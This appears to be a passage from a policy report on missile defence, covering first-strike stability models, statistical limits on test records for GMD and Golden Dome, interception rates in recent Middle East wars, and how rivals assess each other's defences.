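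Defences do not reduce stability in every model. *Interaction of strategic defenses with crisis stability* found that combining boost-phase and midcourse defences would increase stability. In that analysis, defences made retaliation depend more on aircraft, which missile interceptors cannot stop. Kent and Thaler also considered effective bombers critical to any shift towards defence, so the disagreement may partly be about how many bombers would survive.

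### How a small defence can stop a large retaliation

A defence built for a small attack can stop many more warheads in a ragged retaliation. *Strategic Defenses* (Fetter 1994) considers two layers of interceptors, each able to engage 100 warheads and destroy 90 per cent of them. If 100 warheads arrive, the two layers together stop 99. If 600 arrive, each layer can engage a different 100, and together they stop 180.

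The defensive layers can stop still more warheads by spreading out their shots. Suppose each layer had planned to fire three interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor has a 54 per cent chance of hitting. If each layer instead fired one interceptor at each of 300 warheads, it would destroy about 160, and the two layers together would destroy about 320.

Retaliatory missiles would also come from many places, bringing more of the orbiting interceptors within range. Fetter calculates that the interceptors could engage about six times as many Russian land-based missiles if they were launched from bases across the country rather than from a single point. Delays between launches would help the defence further.

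Fetter applied these estimates to the forces that the United States and Russia then planned to keep, 3,500 and 3,000 warheads respectively. In his analysis, each side's defence had about 1,000 interceptors in space and 500 on the ground.

| Warheads remaining | US, peacetime | US, crisis | Russia, peacetime | Russia, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the enemy's first strike | 1,100 | 1,900 | 800 | 1,600 |
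| After the interceptors in space | 600 | 1,300 | 260 | 1,000 |
| After the interceptors on the ground | 130 | 900 | 30 | 540 |

The peacetime columns show how missile defence could make a disarming strike viable, as Pimpale expects. But Fetter assumes that the two layers of defence fail independently. If a single failure disabled both, an attacker expecting 30 Russian warheads would face 800.

Fetter estimated that even 30 nuclear weapons could kill 5 to 10 million people. A state that feared such an attack could keep more submarines at sea and more bombers ready to take off. Kent argued that this would make a crisis safer because it would reduce the benefit of striking first. Fetter warned that it would also create more opportunities for accidents and unauthorized launches.

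### Two states with unequal defences

Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and a first strike leaves the victim with 100. Each state also has a defence that can engage 100 warheads. A's defence stops 80 per cent of the warheads it engages, and B's stops 40 per cent. For simplicity, assume that the attacker fires all its warheads, that the victim fires back all it has left, and that the victim's defence doesn't change how many of its weapons survive.

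| Who strikes first | Warheads that reach A | Warheads that reach B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 960 |
| B | 920 | 60 |

The reliability gap hardly matters to a state that goes second, because 920 and 960 warheads would both be ruinous. It matters much more to the attacker, because B would suffer three times as much retaliation as A would in that position.

State A therefore has the better chance of escaping retaliation if it attacks. But striking first means either state would face 900 fewer warheads, so State B still has a reason to attack if it expects a war, despite its poor defence.

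The index also depends on how much damage the warheads do. Canavan assumes about 1,000 valuable targets on each side, so that *n* warheads destroy a share of 1 − e^(−*n*/1,000). If A strikes first, it loses 2 per cent of what it values and B loses 62 per cent, so A's cost is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.38, or 0.13. If A strikes second, its cost is 0.88, so its break-even chance is 0.13/0.88, or 15 per cent.

| Success rates of the defences | A's break-even chance | B's break-even chance | Index |
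|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 23% | 23% | 0.052 |
| A 40%, B 40% | 19% | 19% | 0.037 |
| A 80%, B 40% | 15% | 20% | 0.030 |
| A 80%, B 80% | 16% | 16% | 0.024 |

Each side's temptation to strike first depends mainly on its own defence. Improving B's defence to match A's would therefore close the gap but make the situation less stable, because B would have less to fear from retaliation.

All these values are very low, whereas the lines on Kent's map ran from 0.8 down to 0.4. They are low mainly because a first strike in the example destroys nine tenths of the victim's weapons. If 500 warheads survived instead of 100, the index with the unequal defences would rise from 0.030 to 0.35, and both break-even chances would be close to 60 per cent. B could do far more for stability by hiding its missiles than by repairing its defence.

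Fear can increase the incentive to strike first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational players could each become more afraid because each knew the other was afraid. In the paper's example, A has reason to attack once it sees a 15 per cent chance of being attacked, and B has reason to attack once it sees a 20 per cent chance. If B knows A's threshold and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A has reached it, B has reason to attack.

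Uncertainty about who would strike first can restrain both sides. In one of Canavan's examples, two equally armed and moderately aggressive states have no reason to start a conflict as long as each has between a 12 and an 88 per cent chance of striking first. A state that was sure of striking first would lose this restraint. AI that could reliably blind a rival's warning network might therefore be dangerous even if it did not improve missile defence.

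The two defences also affect the temptation to launch on warning. If B waits until A's attack has landed, 20 of B's warheads get through. If B fires all 1,000 before the attack lands, 920 get through, 46 times as many. For A, the increase is 16-fold, from 60 to 960. Launching on warning wouldn't save either country, but a state might threaten it to discourage an attack. B has more reason to make that threat because it faces the better defence.

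### When a weakness is usable, unknown or uncertain

Suppose A can disable B's defence just before attacking. B would receive 1,000 warheads instead of 960, and A would still receive 20. Both break-even chances fall by less than one percentage point, because B's defence would have stopped only 40 warheads. If the defence could engage all 1,000 warheads, disabling it would let 400 more through, and A would have a much stronger reason to attack the defence.

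A would be tempted to move first and launch its missiles before B could react or restore the defence. B would be tempted to launch on warning, perhaps as soon as its radars stopped working, so an ordinary fault could start a war. B might also consider attacking while its defence still worked, since A's retaliation would hit B with 60 warheads with the defence and 100 without it.

If A could instead disable the defence at any time, even after absorbing an attack, B would expect 100 warheads in return for a first strike, and its break-even chance would rise to 23 per cent. A would also have less need to launch on warning. The flaw therefore adds to the pressure to attack if A can exploit it only by acting early, but can reduce that pressure if A can also exploit it in retaliation.

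Suppose nobody disables B's defence, but B believes it works 80 per cent of the time. B expects 20 warheads in retaliation instead of 60, and its break-even chance falls from 20 to 16 per cent. If B thinks the chance of an attack by A is 18 per cent, it will strike first, although it would have waited if it had known the defence's true reliability.

B's overestimate of its defence mainly tempts B to strike first, but it could also push A towards launching on warning. B is deterred only by the damage it expects, which is less than A's surviving weapons would do, so A might threaten to fire everything on warning. A could instead tell B about the flaw, but B might dismiss this as a bluff or repair the defence. Canavan notes the related danger that a state may misjudge its rival's costs and attack too early.

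Finally, suppose that A cannot tell whether B's defence works 40 or 80 per cent of the time. This makes little difference to A's temptation to strike first, since A would receive 20 warheads either way. Its break-even chance would be 15 or 16 per cent. But if A had to retaliate with its 100 surviving warheads, either 60 or 20 would get through. A cautious planner would assume 20, so the uncertainty makes A more tempted to launch on warning. B's temptations stay the same if it knows how well its defence works, though A may overestimate them.

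A could also build more weapons. To be sure that 60 warheads got through an 80 per cent defence, it would need 140 survivors, because B's defence can engage only 100 and would stop 80 of them. If only a tenth of its arsenal would survive an attack, A would have to build 400 more warheads. B might see this as preparation for a first strike, even if its defence really worked only 40 per cent of the time.

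A's own defence might also be fragile, with an 80 per cent chance of stopping all 100 surviving warheads and a 20 per cent chance of stopping none. A leader who could not accept losing even one city might be more tempted to attack with this defence than with one that always let about 20 warheads through.

In peacetime, the success threshold makes this gamble worthwhile only if the harm from failure would be less than four times the benefit of success. A leader who expected an attack at any moment might take the gamble anyway, because even if it failed, A would face 100 warheads instead of 920. Doubts about A's defence may therefore restrain A less in a crisis than in peacetime.

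### Fear, politics, third parties and the numbers

Kent used the index only to compare forces and did not claim that it could predict a war. Stress, false information and mistakes about an enemy's intentions can all cause a crisis to escalate out of control, and Kent did not think anyone could quantify them.

In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) thought analysts gave calculations like these too much weight. Davis wrote short stories about how leaders might come to order a first strike, then compared them with research on human error. Most of the plausible routes to a first strike involved desperation or fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable. Frightened leaders might choose to attack because they judged waiting by its worst outcome and attacking by its best.

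Davis also warned that a policy of launching on warning could turn into a policy of attacking first. Officers who doubted they could launch in time might push to attack before any warning came. Davis wanted leaders to hear constantly that their country would not survive a nuclear war even if it struck first. A defence that performs well in tests makes that message harder to believe, whether or not the defence would work in a war.

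Politics can also make a sensible precaution look like a threat. Kent calculated that moving missiles and submarines out of their bases early in a crisis makes both sides safer. Yet Fetter notes that Khrushchev did not raise the alert level of Soviet nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis, presumably because he thought it would make war more likely. The index also leaves out promises to allies. Kent acknowledged that if neither superpower feared a nuclear first strike, an American threat to risk nuclear war over Europe might be less effective.

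A third nuclear state could raise or lower the incentive to strike first. If A fires all its warheads at B and uses up its interceptors against B's retaliation, a third state with 50 warheads can threaten A freely, which gives A a reason not to attack. But Peters fears that two states could join forces against one, and A's defence might not be large enough for both. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the analysis to every possible coalition of the major nuclear states.

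*Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998) describes general agreement that defences reduce stability between two states, particularly at medium and high levels of defence, but says the effect of additional nuclear states is not well understood. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games* reports exercises from 2004 and 2005 in which policy experts played seven nuclear states. Defences did not make the games less stable and may have made them more stable. This is weak evidence, because the players risked nothing and Heritage has long supported missile defence.

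Even between two states, the results depend on the modeller's choices, including what to count as an incentive to strike first. Glasser notes in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990* that there is more than one type of such incentive.

The damage curve is another such choice. With 1,000 targets on each side, 20 warheads destroy only 2 per cent of what a state values, which is hard to reconcile with the millions of people they could kill in cities. If each side instead had 100 targets that mattered, the break-even chance would be 57 per cent for both states without defences, but 16 per cent for A and 36 per cent for B with them. The reliability gap would then separate the two states by about 20 percentage points instead of four, with no change in how well either defence worked.

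## What tests and combat show about a system's reliability

A government can test its own nuclear countermeasure for decades and still know its reliability only roughly. The main American defence against long-range missiles has hit its target in 12 of 20 tests, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Combat has produced many more interceptions to study, but most involved slower, shorter-range weapons without decoys, and analysts disagree about how many of those weapons got through.

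### The American midcourse record

The 44 interceptors in Alaska and California belong to the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system. By June 2014, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, had counted nine successes in 17 intercept tests. Grego counted eight, because in one test the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. The Pentagon's testing director scored that test as "a hit, but not a kill".

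All three tests since then have succeeded. In 2017 an interceptor hit an intercontinental-class target for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* describes a 2019 test that fired two interceptors at one such target. In December 2023 an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*. The contractor Northrop Grumman describes that as the programme's final planned flight test.

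A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how uncertain a system's reliability remains after a short record. If the system succeeded 12 times in 20, the lower end of the interval is the reliability at which it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of 12 or more successes. The upper end is the reliability at which it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of 12 or fewer.

| Record | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
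|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 (the agency's scoring) | 60% | 36–81% |
| 11 of 20 (Grego's stricter scoring) | 55% | 32–77% |
| 12 of 21 (a tally that also circulates) | 57% | 34–78% |
| 4 of 4 (the most recent tests) | 100% | 40–100% |

Supporters could fairly object that the early failures involved prototypes, or faults that engineers have since repaired. But excluding the old tests would discard most of the evidence, and a few successes could be luck. A system that worked only half the time would pass four tests in a row one time in 16.

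The Missile Defense Agency has also published a pooled record of 92 successes in 112 attempts since 2001, or 82 per cent. This record includes Patriot and THAAD, which are designed to intercept shorter-range missiles. The larger sample gives a narrower confidence interval, but for the average success rate of several systems, most of which could not defend Los Angeles against a North Korean missile.

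Even the GMD figures apply only to the test conditions. Grego points out that an interceptor has no single kill probability, because its chances depend on factors such as the angle of approach, the time of day and whether the warhead is tumbling. The agency's director said that the 2017 test replicated a real threat. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, describe the tests as highly scripted and say all took place in conditions that favoured the defence. Only two of the 12 successes, in 2017 and 2019, were against intercontinental-class targets.

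### How officials reach "the high 90s"

In December 2010 General Patrick O'Reilly, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the chance of stopping one missile fired from Iran at New York was "well in the high 90s". Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) reconstructs the likely calculation. O'Reilly said the figure would start to fall only if more than seven missiles came at once. With 30 interceptors, that suggests firing four at each missile. If each interceptor hits 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four miss is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, so the defence succeeds 97.4 per cent of the time.

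The claim could be true even if each interceptor missed four times in ten, and it applies only to a single missile. Stopping all seven missiles with the same confidence would require each interceptor to hit about 75 per cent of the time.

The 60 per cent is uncertain, so any official claim of 97 per cent for four shots is uncertain too. If the true figure were 36 per cent, at the bottom of the interval, at least one of four independent shots would succeed 83 per cent of the time. If it were 81 per cent, at the top, at least one would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

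There is even less evidence for the assumption of independence, because the 2019 test is the only one in the record that fired a salvo, and it used two interceptors instead of four. Failed tests have also revealed shared faults, including the guidance and battery problems that Grego describes. The battery fault was discovered only in the summer of 2013, so it probably already existed when O'Reilly testified, although nobody could have allowed for it. With a 10 per cent chance of such a fault, four shots would succeed only about 88 per cent of the time.

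### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

In Wilkening's model, a defence needs a shared-failure rate below 2.2 per cent to have an 80 per cent chance of stopping ten warheads. An owner could try to show that its system meets this limit by completing a long enough series of tests without a shared failure. If the true rate is *c*, the chance of *n* such tests in a row is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The owner can rule out *c* with 95 per cent confidence once that chance falls below 5 per cent.

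| Shared failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2.2% | 135 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single shared failure would raise the number of tests required from 135 to 214. The United States carried out three GMD intercept tests in the nine and a half years after June 2014. At that pace, 135 tests would take more than 400 years.

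Cost is a smaller obstacle to testing than it may seem. At about $70 million each, 135 interceptors would cost roughly $9.5 billion, less than 1 per cent of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome, though targets and test ranges would cost extra. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to a tenth, all 135 would cost under $1 billion. Cheap production may lower quality, but an owner that spent some of the savings on testing could know its system's reliability much better than the United States knows GMD's.

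A harder problem is that this calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of wartime conditions. A series of 135 tests without a failure limits the failure rate against the familiar targets used, but it provides almost no evidence about a fault that appears only when an enemy uses a particular trick. It is worth the owner hiring a team to play the enemy, but the team can test only the tricks it thinks of.

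The American submarine missile Trident II has a far better test record. *The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems* (Levy, 2005) reports that one laboratory had analysed about 100 Trident II flights and had the equivalent of about 220 full-time staff evaluating submarine missiles. The navy picks missiles at random for test launches throughout the weapon's life. Engineers use satellite tracking and telemetry (performance data that the missile radios back in flight) to estimate underlying errors such as gyroscope drift. They combine estimates from flights on different paths to predict the missile's accuracy on an untested path, with a stated margin of error.

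Even 100 flights without a shared failure would rule out only shared-failure rates above about 3 per cent. Levy thought missile defence needed the same standard of evidence, but the method should work less well there. A gyroscope drifts according to the same physics whatever the target, so flights on one path help predict performance on another. Success against one decoy may be weak evidence of success against the next, because an opponent designs the next one to be different.

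### Golden Dome's tests in the summer of 2026

Golden Dome's managers held their first two large tests in the summer of 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. This was probably the test that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that month, in which an autonomous system used a directed-energy weapon against drones and cruise missiles. Hegseth said the test "dynamically defeated every threat", but the Pentagon gave no technical details of the weapon, according to The Debrief (2026).

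The second test seems to have taken place in late July. *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that on 20 August General Guetlein said a test three or four weeks earlier had used real hardware and shot down everything in the air within 34 minutes. He would not say what equipment or targets the test used, but he said it proved the equipment would "absolutely be effective against the threat". Nine days earlier he had been more careful, saying that the White Sands test was "a fraction" of what the programme had to do by 2028 (*Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests*, Aerospace America, 2026).

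Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, told an intelligence conference in Maryland that the tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons over larger distances than before, DefenseScoop reports. This is a sensible way to begin, because a fault in the network that passes data to the weapons could affect every kind of interception, and testing against drones is a cheap way to look for one.

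But these results are weak evidence of how well a system would work against nuclear missiles. Drones and cruise missiles are far slower than a long-range warhead, and they fly through the air, where a light decoy would quickly fall behind. The software therefore did not have to pick out a warhead from a cloud of balloons. Burning through a drone at short range also does not prove that a beam can reach a warhead in space.

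Every target in a 34-minute test faces the same software, in the same weather, on the same day. A hidden fault that would disable the whole defence therefore has only one chance to appear, whether the operators shoot down five targets or 50. Two tests without a failure can rule out only a shared failure rate above 78 per cent.

The parts meant to stop long-range missiles are further behind. The companies competing to build space-based interceptors have passed the first of four stages, which covers designs and component tests, and two of them plan to demonstrate their technology in space by the end of 2027. Guetlein has promised a working system by the summer of 2028. Six successful intercept tests by one company between those dates would rule out only shared failure rates above 39 per cent.

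Guetlein says that the 2028 system will rely mostly on weapons the United States already owns. For long-range missiles, that means GMD, which has succeeded in 12 of 20 tests. Motor problems delayed its replacement interceptor by 18 months, and the interceptor had not reached its design review by August 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

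The United States has also put major parts into service before testing them fully. Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025) reports that it installed a large radar in Alaska in late 2021, before anyone had verified that the radar could guide GMD's interceptors. The radar first tracked a live target resembling an intercontinental missile in June 2025. The interception in that test was simulated, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*.

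Levy wanted an independent evaluator to combine the results from every part of a missile defence. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office comes closest to being one, and its director's refusal to count a glancing blow as a kill shows why independence matters. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Hegseth and Guetlein, who announced the successes of 2026, both have a stake in the programme.

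### What combat has shown

The American Patriot in 1991 is the clearest case of a defence doing much worse in war than its designers expected. Iraq's missiles were so badly built that they swerved on the way down, and fragments of their boosters confused the defence, though Iraq intended neither effect as a countermeasure. Wilkening puts Patriot's single-shot kill probability at 9 to 25 per cent, "and possibly lower", well below the original estimates. Four independent shots with a kill probability of 80 per cent each would stop a missile 99.8 per cent of the time, but at 9 to 25 per cent each they would stop it only 31 to 68 per cent of the time.

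Israel's defences have done much better against Iran, though their interception rate depends on which weapons are counted. After Iran's attack in April 2024, the Israeli military claimed that it had intercepted 99 per cent of the drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright estimate that Iran launched 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, that about half failed on their own, and that nine or ten of the remaining 50 to 70 hit Israel. On that estimate, the defence stopped 80 to 87 per cent of the ballistic missiles that did not fail. The 99 per cent figure also included slow drones and missiles that failed on their own.

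Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel shows how much estimates of a system's reliability can depend on assumptions. Iran fired 181 ballistic missiles, and 44 or 45 hit the ground in Israel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025).

| How one counts | Missiles to stop | Missiles that got through | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Iran's missiles failed on their own | about 90 | 45 | 50% |
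| A tenth failed on their own | about 165 | 45 | 73% |
| Only the Tel Aviv area | 50–65 | 9–10 | 80–86% |

The first row mistakenly applies the April failure rate to October. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* argues that people often do this, although only about a tenth of the missiles failed in October. The other two rows differ because at least 32 missiles hit a single air base, Nevatim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks Iran overwhelmed the defences there. Fetter and Wright think Israel may have let many of those missiles land to save interceptors for its cities. If they are right, those hits are not evidence of how reliable the defences are.

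None of these figures gives the reliability of a single interceptor, because Israel has not said how many it fired at each missile. If it fired two at each, an overall interception rate of 80 to 85 per cent would mean that each interceptor worked about 55 to 60 per cent of the time.

Israel's defences let more Iranian missiles through as the 12-day war of June 2025 went on. *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel's Storied Air Defenses* (Faucon and Smith, 2025) reports that 8 per cent got through in the first half of the war and 16 per cent in the second. A separate analysis by the Telegraph, described in the Express Tribune, also found that about 16 per cent were getting through by the seventh day. Iran changed its tactics, but Israel was also running short of interceptors, and both would raise the share of missiles that got through.

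Al-Quds' *Hebrew Report Reveals Air Defense Systems Failed to Intercept a Quarter* (2026) gives leaked Israeli figures for the war that began on 28 February 2026. They suggest that 77 of nearly 650 missiles, about 12 per cent, got through over forty days, and that the share rose to about a quarter in the last week.

The Gulf states reported higher rates. The United Arab Emirates said it had detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day and intercepted all but five, which fell into the sea (Binnie 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). By 10 March it claimed to have stopped 99 per cent of missiles and 94 per cent of drones (Armstrong 2026, *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*). Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, gives 80 to 90 per cent for some Gulf states, but notes that the United States has not verified the figures and that they may include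 American interceptions.

An interception also doesn't always prevent damage. According to JINSA (2026), a Washington research institute, more than half of the missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2026 carried cluster munitions, which could scatter over a wide area even if an interceptor hit the missile.

These wars partly support trust in missile defence. Iran deliberately attacked the radars and their links to the interceptor batteries in 2026, and JINSA says this eroded the warning network. The defence got worse but did not collapse. One reason may be that it had many batteries of different kinds in several countries, so no single fault could disable them all. A national defence that relies on one command system might fail more suddenly.

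Iran's air defences collapsed in the 2025 war with Israel. They had shot down a few American drones in earlier years, and Iran had advertised them as a threat to the most advanced aircraft. Israel destroyed several of the radars before and during the opening of the war, and within days claimed complete control of the air. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Iran could point only to one destroyed Israeli drone and an American cruise missile that had probably flown into the ground on its way to the target. The institute cites an earlier study which found that Iran had linked its warning radars poorly to its missile batteries. The few earlier successes against single drones had not exposed that weakness.

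Israel's results also depended on attacks against Iran's launchers. No Iranian salvo in June 2025 was as large as the one in October 2024, because Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers and sealing the tunnels that held them. The defence faced a weakened retaliation, which supports Pimpale's point that a first strike makes interception easier. Even so, the defence used about a quarter of the THAAD interceptors the United States had bought since 2010.

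Applying any of these percentages to a nuclear attack would be a mistake. As Fetter and Wright point out, Israel was defending a small area against medium-range missiles without penetration aids, and each missile that got through did limited damage. The trend over the course of a war may not apply either. Iran learned by firing repeated salvos, while a nuclear attacker would probably have to succeed on its first attempt, though it could study how the same defences performed in earlier, conventional wars.

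### Software updates and simulations

GMD's 20 tests covered more than one version of the system. In the 2023 test, new software let the interceptor skip one of its three booster stages and release its kill vehicle earlier, according to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests improved missile defence system*. The earlier tests provide little evidence of how reliable the new release method is, and one success is compatible with any reliability above 2.5 per cent.

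AI would make this problem worse. When engineers replace a battery, most of the old test results still apply because the thrusters stay the same, but retraining a neural network to recognize a new decoy may change any of its other judgements, including ones it used to get right. Suppose an owner has completed 135 clean tests and ruled out shared failure rates above 2.2 per cent. If it then retrains the software, and there is a 3 per cent chance that the new version contains a fault that would disable the defence in war, the owner can be confident only that the risk is below about 5 per cent. It would need dozens of new tests to regain its earlier confidence.

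Leaving the software unchanged would not solve the problem, because rivals will keep changing their missiles. A rival that introduced new decoys often enough could force the owner to choose between old software with a good record and new software with almost no record. Golden Dome's software will presumably change many times between the 2026 tests and the system's promised start in 2028, so those tests will mostly be evidence about versions no longer in use.

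The owner can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying recordings of old tests through the new software. This is cheap, and it would catch a new version that could no longer recognize a familiar target. The owner could also run the old and new versions side by side and have engineers examine every case where the results differ. Neither method tests the software against a decoy that nobody has recorded.

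Levy writes that simulations by themselves "provide no new information", since they only work out the consequences of their makers' assumptions. This is true of information about the physical world. A simulation of GMD would not have shown that the thrusters' vibration upset the guidance unit unless its makers had included the vibration. A million simulated attacks without a shared failure would put the rate of such failures below 0.0003 per cent inside the simulator. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator omits the fault that matters, the owner still faces a risk of shared failure of up to 5 per cent.

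Levy's verdict is too harsh for software, though. A simulator can run the same program that would run in a war, so a crash or a wrong assignment of interceptors in simulation may well be a real fault. AI could search millions of simulated attacks, far more than any test range could stage, for the combinations that cause such failures. The Missile Defense Agency uses its flight tests partly to check its simulations against reality, and it would have to keep doing so as the software and the threats changed. Simulation is therefore much better for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

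## How to judge a rival's system without its test data

If the owner of a nuclear countermeasure knows its reliability only roughly after decades of tests, a rival will know even less. The rival can often work out the most that a system could do, such as how many warheads it could engage, but seldom how likely the system is to do it. In the best-documented Cold War cases, American planners mostly prepared, at great expense, for stronger Soviet missile defences than actually existed.

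### Watching the tests

Missile tests are hard to hide because rockets are hot, bright and fast. An observer's radar can measure the speed and height of the interceptor and its target, while infrared satellites time their engine burns. These measurements show how far the interceptor can reach and how quickly. The observer can also count the tests and may see whether the two objects collided, but it won't know what each test was for. A planned miss to check the sensors could look like a failure, and the GMD test that ended in a glancing blow might have looked like a success.

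Other countries can also intercept the telemetry that a missile radios to its owner. During the Cold War the United States did this from ground stations, aircraft and satellites. The Space Review reports that the United States paid the Shah of Iran to use land at his hunting palace for this purpose. Telemetry can reveal why a missile failed, such as a loss of engine pressure, while radar would show only that it fell short. Another article in The Space Review explains that analysts combined telemetry with satellite photographs to assess what Soviet weapons could do.

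Receivers can detect a radar by its transmissions, but a radar deep inside a country may be out of range of foreign receivers. In the 1960s American engineers got round this by listening for Soviet radar signals that had bounced off the Moon. Eliot writes in *Moon Bounce Elint*, a declassified CIA article, that the reflected signals were more than a million billion times weaker than those an aircraft would have received ten miles from the radar. The Moon had to be near the radar's horizon and visible from America at the same time, so a site in California could listen for at most 18 hours a month.

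The engineers still learned a lot about the radar, which the Americans called Hen House. Its peak power was about 25 megawatts, and it could pause briefly on each target while it continued to scan. Soviet crews made the measurements easier by tracking the Moon for up to half an hour at a time, apparently for practice. But none of the measurements showed how well the system behind the radar could tell a warhead from a decoy.

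The owner also has some control over what others see. *An enigma behind the curtain*, Manteuffel's history of American intelligence on Soviet defences, points out that the Soviets could work under roofs and test when no satellite was overhead. They could not hide missiles that had to stand on launchers for days, so the Americans learned much more about deployed weapons than about weapons in development.

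### Telemetry exchanges and what encryption hides

Under the START treaty, which expired in December 2009, Washington and Moscow exchanged telemetry recordings from all test flights of their long-range missiles, along with the equipment and information needed to read them. With a few exceptions, neither side could deliberately block the other from receiving the signals. The recordings helped each side check compliance with the treaty's limits on how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it could release (State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, *New START Treaty and Telemetry*, 2010).

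New START, which took effect in 2011, had no rules that needed telemetry to verify. The two governments agreed to exchange recordings from up to five launches a year for the sake of openness, and the country that made the launches chose which ones to share. Under the treaty's *Annex on Telemetric Information*, a country could not encrypt data from a launch it planned to share, but it could hide the data from any other launch. The annex also excluded data from re-entry vehicles and other objects that a missile carries into space, presumably including decoys. A critic in The Daily Signal complained that the two sides had agreed on only one exchange a year, and predicted that Russia would choose launches of its ageing missiles.

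Encryption hides what the instruments on board a missile measure, such as temperatures and pressures. It doesn't hide the missile's path or the heat of its engines, so an observer can still estimate its speed and burn time. But the observer loses most of the evidence about why the missile performed well or badly, and so about whether a fault is likely to recur.

The telemetry exchanges under New START never covered missile defence interceptors, so they could help a state judge a rival's missiles but not its missile defences. Russia stopped sending telemetry in 2023 and the United States did the same in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Twelve days later, an American official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep observing its limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

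The end of the exchanges probably matters more to designers of boost-phase defences, who need to know how rockets accelerate, than to anyone judging a rival's interceptors. Other methods can also work quite well. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States, without inspections, judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during 2024. But an agreement to share data from interceptor tests would be new, since there is no earlier exchange to resume.

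### Counting interceptors around Moscow

Some limits on a defence hold no matter how good its software is. If *W* warheads arrive and the defence has *I* interceptors, each able to destroy at most *m* warheads, then at least *W* − *mI* get through. With 150 warheads and 100 interceptors that can each destroy one, at least 50 get through. Manteuffel explains that American planners in the 1960s saw sending more warheads than the interceptors could destroy as the only guaranteed way to beat Soviet defences, because nobody could promise that decoys or jammers would work.

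Radar power sets another limit, and a rival can estimate its effect without knowing the power precisely. Other things being equal, a radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of its power, so doubling the power extends the range by only 19 per cent. If the true power of Hen House was twice the American estimate, its range was less than a fifth greater than analysts would have calculated. Interceptors in orbit are also easy to track, and a rival can work out how many could reach its silos at any moment.

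These ceilings don't show how far below them the defence will perform, because working and broken interceptors look the same in a photograph. The real ceiling can also be higher than the estimate if the owner has hidden interceptors or can reload its launchers quickly.

The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in 1962. In a 1965 estimate, the CIA admitted that its analysts did not know how the system would work, but thought that by 1975 the Soviets could be defending 20 to 30 areas. American planners went further and based one calculation on 4,500 Soviet long-range interceptors, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviets eventually built 64 launchers around Moscow, half the number they had intended and about one for every 70 interceptors in the American calculation.

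The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, an October 1968 intelligence estimate, reported that the Soviets had cut back the Moscow system and had no missile defences elsewhere. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, which uses figures from October 1972, called Soviet missile defences negligible. By then a treaty limited missile defences, so the 1965 forecast was not purely a mistake about what the Soviets could have built. The Soviets later expanded the Moscow system to about 100 interceptors in two layers, but American officials still thought it would be relatively easy to defeat, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*.

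The quality of the Moscow system hardly mattered to the United States. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* records an argument that the Americans needed little more intelligence about the system, because they already had or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger defence. The main exception was the possibility that the Soviets would adapt their air defences to stop missiles.

The same Soviet system could be a minor problem for one rival and a very expensive one for another. Britain could count on having only one missile submarine at sea, which carried 16 missiles with three warheads each. Those 48 warheads could not exhaust 64 interceptors, so Britain spent about £1 billion on a programme called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and other penetration aids. Its success would have depended on whether Soviet radars and computers could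 tell the decoys from the warheads. That is much harder to judge from outside than the number of launchers, and nobody ever found out.

### What purchases suggest, and the argument over Tallinn

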